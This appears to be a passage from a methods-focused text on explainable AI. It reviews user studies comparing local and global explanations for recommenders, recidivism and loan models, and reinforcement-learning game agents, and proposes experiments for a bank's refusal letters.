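The groups need to be much larger than those in the music study. Suppose 70% of predictions are right with the abstract letter and 80% with the exact one. The bank would need about 290 independent predictions for each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Predictions by the same person aren't independent, so asking 10 people 29 questions each wouldn't be enough.

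## Testing local against global explanations on people

An experiment on specificity can keep the region fixed and change only the wording. Comparing local with global explanations is harder, because the reasons for one decision and a description of the whole model usually contain different information. Ana's bank would have to compare a letter about her own refusal, the two-of-three rule, and a letter containing both. Researchers have made similar comparisons with recommended papers, predictions about criminal defendants, and computer players of Pacman.

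### Recommended papers

Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested all three options on a system that recommends computer-science papers. The system gives each term a weight and scores a paper by the terms in it. The global explanation listed the 80 terms with the highest weights. The local explanation listed the two to four terms that contributed most to one paper's score.

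In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Half used the local and global explanations in turn, and the other half had both at once. The second group agreed more strongly that they could explain how the system should change (*p* = 0.015 against global alone and 0.030 against local alone), but neither difference remained significant after correction for the many ratings compared. The ratings measured people's confidence, and nobody checked whether their proposed changes would have worked.

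The tasks in the second experiment had right answers. Another 30 researchers marked which of six recommended papers were irrelevant to a set topic, then predicted how the system would rank three new ones. No group scored significantly better than another. On one of the two topics, people with both explanations took longer over the irrelevant papers than people with either one alone. They also took longer over the ranking than people with only the global list. A small follow-up study did not confirm that either kind of explanation had an advantage.

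The global list saved time only on the misinformation topic, and Radensky and colleagues suggest this is because the problem with that feed was easier to see in the list. The feed recommended only papers on coronavirus, and "covid" appeared near the top of its list. The other feed, about educational technology for diverse users, missed papers about gender. Its list contained terms that belonged there, such as "cultural", so readers had to notice that other terms were absent.

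### Unfair decisions and unfair models

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Reach | Content |
|---|---|---|
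| Influence | Global | How strongly each feature counts, in plus and minus signs |
| Demographic | Global | For each feature, how many people in that category had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | Changes to a single feature that would reverse this prediction |
| Case-based | Local | How many people with identical features had the predicted outcome |

Half the participants judged a model trained on raw data, which counted being African American against a defendant. The other half judged a model trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce this bias. Everyone rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. In two of the six cases, the raw-data model would have reversed its prediction if the defendant's race had been different.

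Participants rated those two predictions as less fair than the other four, and the gap was wider with local explanations. The clearest difference was between the sensitivity and influence explanations (*p* = 0.02). Two other local-global comparisons were borderline (both *p* = 0.07). The sensitivity explanation had an obvious advantage, because readers could see directly from it that a different race would have changed the result.

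A sensitivity explanation could also mislead people about the model. The weight for race is the same for every defendant, but a sensitivity explanation mentions race only when changing it would reverse the prediction. That was true of 23 out of about 1,000 test cases, all of them close calls. People who read the explanation for any other case would see no sign that race counted. In the experiment, a third of the cases people saw were ones where race was mentioned. But someone who read six explanations picked at random would have only about a one in eight chance of seeing race mentioned.

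Participants' opinions also affected their fairness ratings. A third of them considered race a fair or neutral feature, and they did not rate the raw-data model less fair than the altered one. People who already trusted machine learning rated predictions as even fairer when they had a global explanation. A high fairness rating therefore doesn't show that a reader has understood the model.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, measured understanding and trust separately. They showed 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, seven loan decisions, each with a local explanation. Most participants saw a biased model, which in a test approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Two of the applicants differed only in sex, and the biased model approved just one of them. Participants answered questions such as which feature had mattered most,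 and rated how much they trusted the model.

Among the 438 people in the first part of the study, those who understood the explanations better trusted the model less (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each of those went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so the indirect effect was

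0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63.

The remaining direct effect of comprehension on trust was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero.

Follow-up experiments tested whether these links were causal. Adding exact values to a chart raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44, so the loss of trust was a sensible reaction to a bad model. But making a chart of the biased model more complicated also raised trust by 0.20, so a bank could gain trust by giving a worse explanation.

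The study shows that people can notice a fault in a whole model from a handful of local explanations. The researchers helped them by choosing the seven cases and including a matched pair. The study did not include a global explanation for comparison, and its comprehension questions covered only the decisions on the screen. Participants who answered them correctly might still have been unable to predict the model's decision on a new applicant.

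### Watching an agent play

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people clips of three agents playing Pacman. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. One played for points, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Such an agent estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*.

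The global explanation was a summary made of five short clips from situations where the choice of action mattered most, measured by

importance of *s* = highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − second-highest *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Other participants saw five clips picked at random from the agent's play. Half of each group also had a local explanation, a green overlay that highlighted the parts of the screen that had most influenced each move. Everyone chose the better player in three pairs of agents and named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy:

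| Clips | Highlights | Better player chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Important clips significantly improved the object scores, with or without highlights. They also helped people choose the better player, though this difference was significant only without highlights. Highlights made no significant difference to either result. People mentioned the highlights in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers, and some found them hard to follow in a moving video.

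No group saw local explanations alone. Huber and colleagues point out that this would have been impossible, because someone has to choose which situations to explain, and that choice conveys something about how the agent behaves in general. The same applies to the choice of the seven loan decisions in the study of biased models.

A second experiment got nearly the opposite result. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the highlights with bar charts. They trained agents to estimate each kind of reward separately, so that

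*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*),

where *i* runs over rewards such as eating pills or eating ghosts. The charts showed these parts for a single situation. In all, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, they had to say which one the agent valued more, or that it valued them equally.

The local charts significantly improved people's answers in both settings. The important situations helped only in Pacman, and adding them to the charts made no significant difference overall. They may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people judged that preference correctly this often:

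| Situations | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Important | 26% | 55% |

Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The figures of 44% and 55% are too uncertain to show that the important situations helped people who had charts.

The highlights and the charts were both local, so locality can't explain why the charts worked and the highlights failed. The question was about rewards and the bars measured rewards, so the charts nearly displayed the answer. A highlight shows where an agent gets its information, but the viewer still has to work out the agent's goals. Septon and colleagues also used still images with the charts, partly because moving highlights had been hard to read.

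### When people can check for themselves

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) try to settle whether people who have a local explanation also benefit from a global one. They say global explanations improved understanding or curbed overtrust in the fairness experiment by Dodge and colleagues and a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin. They contrast these with a 2024 study by Ahn and colleagues and a 2022 study of content moderation by Lai and colleagues, in which global explanations added work without improving performance.

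Their proposed reason is that global explanations help when people can't tell from the input whether a decision is right. A table of facts about a defendant doesn't show whether he will reoffend, so it helps to know how the model uses each fact. A comment moderator, by contrast, can read the comment and decide whether the model is right.

This is plausible, and the recommender results fit it, since researchers can judge a paper by its abstract. But those researchers did no better with local explanations either, so being able to check the source may make every kind of explanation less useful.

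The survey's evidence is also weaker than its summary suggests. Its table lists the data in the study by Ahn and colleagues as categories and ordered values, with no text, which is the kind of task where global explanations were supposed to help. It cites Wang and Yin's experiment as showing benefits from global explanations, but elsewhere cites it as finding no effect. Dodge and colleagues asked people how fair each prediction was, which measures neither understanding nor overtrust.

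People's prior knowledge may matter as much as what they can check. According to *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Wang and Yin's experiment covered predictions about reoffending and forest cover, and the value of the explanations depended largely on people's expertise in the subject. Most people have some idea of what leads to crime, but few know which trees grow on which soil.

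A direct test would keep the model and its predictions the same. Moderators could judge flagged comments with or without a global explanation, and see either the full comment or only the features the model extracted from it. If Ziadeh and Knoche are right, the global explanation should help more when the comment is hidden.

### Differences other than reach

None of these experiments isolates locality, because the explanations also differed in other ways:

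| Experiment | Local explanation | Global explanation | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radensky and colleagues | Two to four terms for a paper | 80 terms for the feed | Length, layout |
| Dodge and colleagues | Reversing changes or identical cases | Weights or percentages for every feature | Length, kind of information |
| Huber and colleagues | Highlights on a video | Selection of clips | Format, no local explanation alone |
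| Septon and colleagues | Bar charts on still images | Selection of situations, as videos when there were no charts | Format, kind of information |

Layout alone can change how much people use an explanation. In the second recommender experiment, people with only local explanations could open all of them with one click, and they opened individual explanations 9.3 times on average. People who also had the global list could open only one explanation at a time, and they did so 2.7 times on average. In the first experiment, the terms were also controls for adjusting the feed, so people who valued the global list may have valued it for the extra controls.

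Showing people local and global explanations together makes it impossible to separate their effects. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) divided 196 people into two groups. One saw accuracy percentages, and the other saw the percentages plus a picture that combined both kinds of explanation. Any difference between the groups could come from either kind of explanation or from having a picture at all.

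Ana's bank could do better by using the same applicants as in its experiment on specificity, who have all been in their job for at least a year. Two letters can then state the same conditions:

- "We refused you because your income is below 30,000 and your debts exceed 40% of it."
- "We refuse exactly those applicants whose income is below 30,000 and whose debts exceed 40% of it."

The two letters have the same thresholds, format and number of conditions. Only the second states how the model treats everyone else, so a difference in how well people predict new decisions would come from that claim. A third group that gets both letters would show whether the combination helps or only adds reading time.

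All the experiments described here used classifiers, recommenders or game-playing agents. A comparison using a language model would also need to check the accuracy of the explanations, because the model's general account of how it answers questions may be less accurate than the reason it gives for one answer. Readers could then do worse with the global explanation because it was false, even if a true one would have helped them.

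### Extending one case's reasons to others

Suppose Ana shows her letter to a friend who earns 27,000, has few debts and has been in his job for three years. He sees that a low income counted against her and decides not to apply, although the model would accept him. The letter is correct about Ana, but he has applied part of her reason to his own case, which the full reason doesn't cover.

People find it hard to apply explanations of single cases to new ones. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested maps that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. The maps helped people learn some of the features the classifier responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. According to Huber and colleagues, people who saw such maps were right only about 60%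 of the time. These results don't show how often people applied a reason too broadly and how often they had no idea what to predict.

People can sometimes correctly extend a reason to new cases. Those who saw bar charts of rewards inferred an agent's priorities from five or eight situations, and this worked because each agent had learned from the same rewards throughout. Extending a reason is a mistake when the model behaves differently in the new cases, so a test has to include such cases.

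For Ana's letter, the region is everyone with an income below 30,000 and debts above 40% of it. The bank could give people the letter and ask them to predict decisions about four new applicants. This table shows what the model would do and what two kinds of mistaken reader would predict:

| Income, debts, time in job | In the region? | Model | "A low income is enough" | "Only people like Ana are refused" |
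|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000, 50%, 3 years | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 27,000, 20%, 3 years | No | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| 27,000, 20%, 6 months | No | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| 45,000, 20%, 3 years | No | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Both readers are right about the first applicant, so a test with only cases from inside the region would miss both mistakes. The second applicant reveals the mistake of the reader who thinks a low income is enough. The third reveals the mistake of the reader who treats Ana's reason as the only one, and the fourth reveals neither. Someone who understands exactly what the letter covers would say that it doesn't settle the last three cases, so the bank should ask for a prediction in every case and then ask separately whether the letter settles it.

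Some people would expect the second applicant to be refused anyway, so this experiment also needs a group without a letter. For applicants outside the region whom the model accepts,

overextension = share of predictions that say "refuse" with the letter − share that say "refuse" without it.

If the shares were 60% and 35%, the letter would have raised the share of wrong predictions by 25 percentage points. A negative figure would mean the letter had made people more cautious about predicting refusals.

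The bank should also report accuracy inside and outside the region separately, because overall accuracy depends on how many of the test cases are inside it. Suppose readers of the local letter judge 95% of cases correctly inside the region and 50% outside it, while readers of the two-of-three rule judge 85% correctly in both, because they sometimes miscount the conditions. If 80% of the test cases are inside the region, readers of the local letter score higher overall, 86% to 85%. If half are inside, they score lower, 72.5% to 85%.

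One possible remedy is to state the region in the explanation. Instead of giving Ana the single figure of 29,250, the bank could tell her that any income of at least that much would be enough, with the same conditions about her debts and job. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared these two types of explanation in an experiment on house prices. Participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction, and chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Only the explanations that gave a range significantly improved understanding and trust compared with a control group. That doesn't prove that ranges are better than single points, because one group can differ significantly from the control while the other doesn't, even when the difference between the two groups is small.
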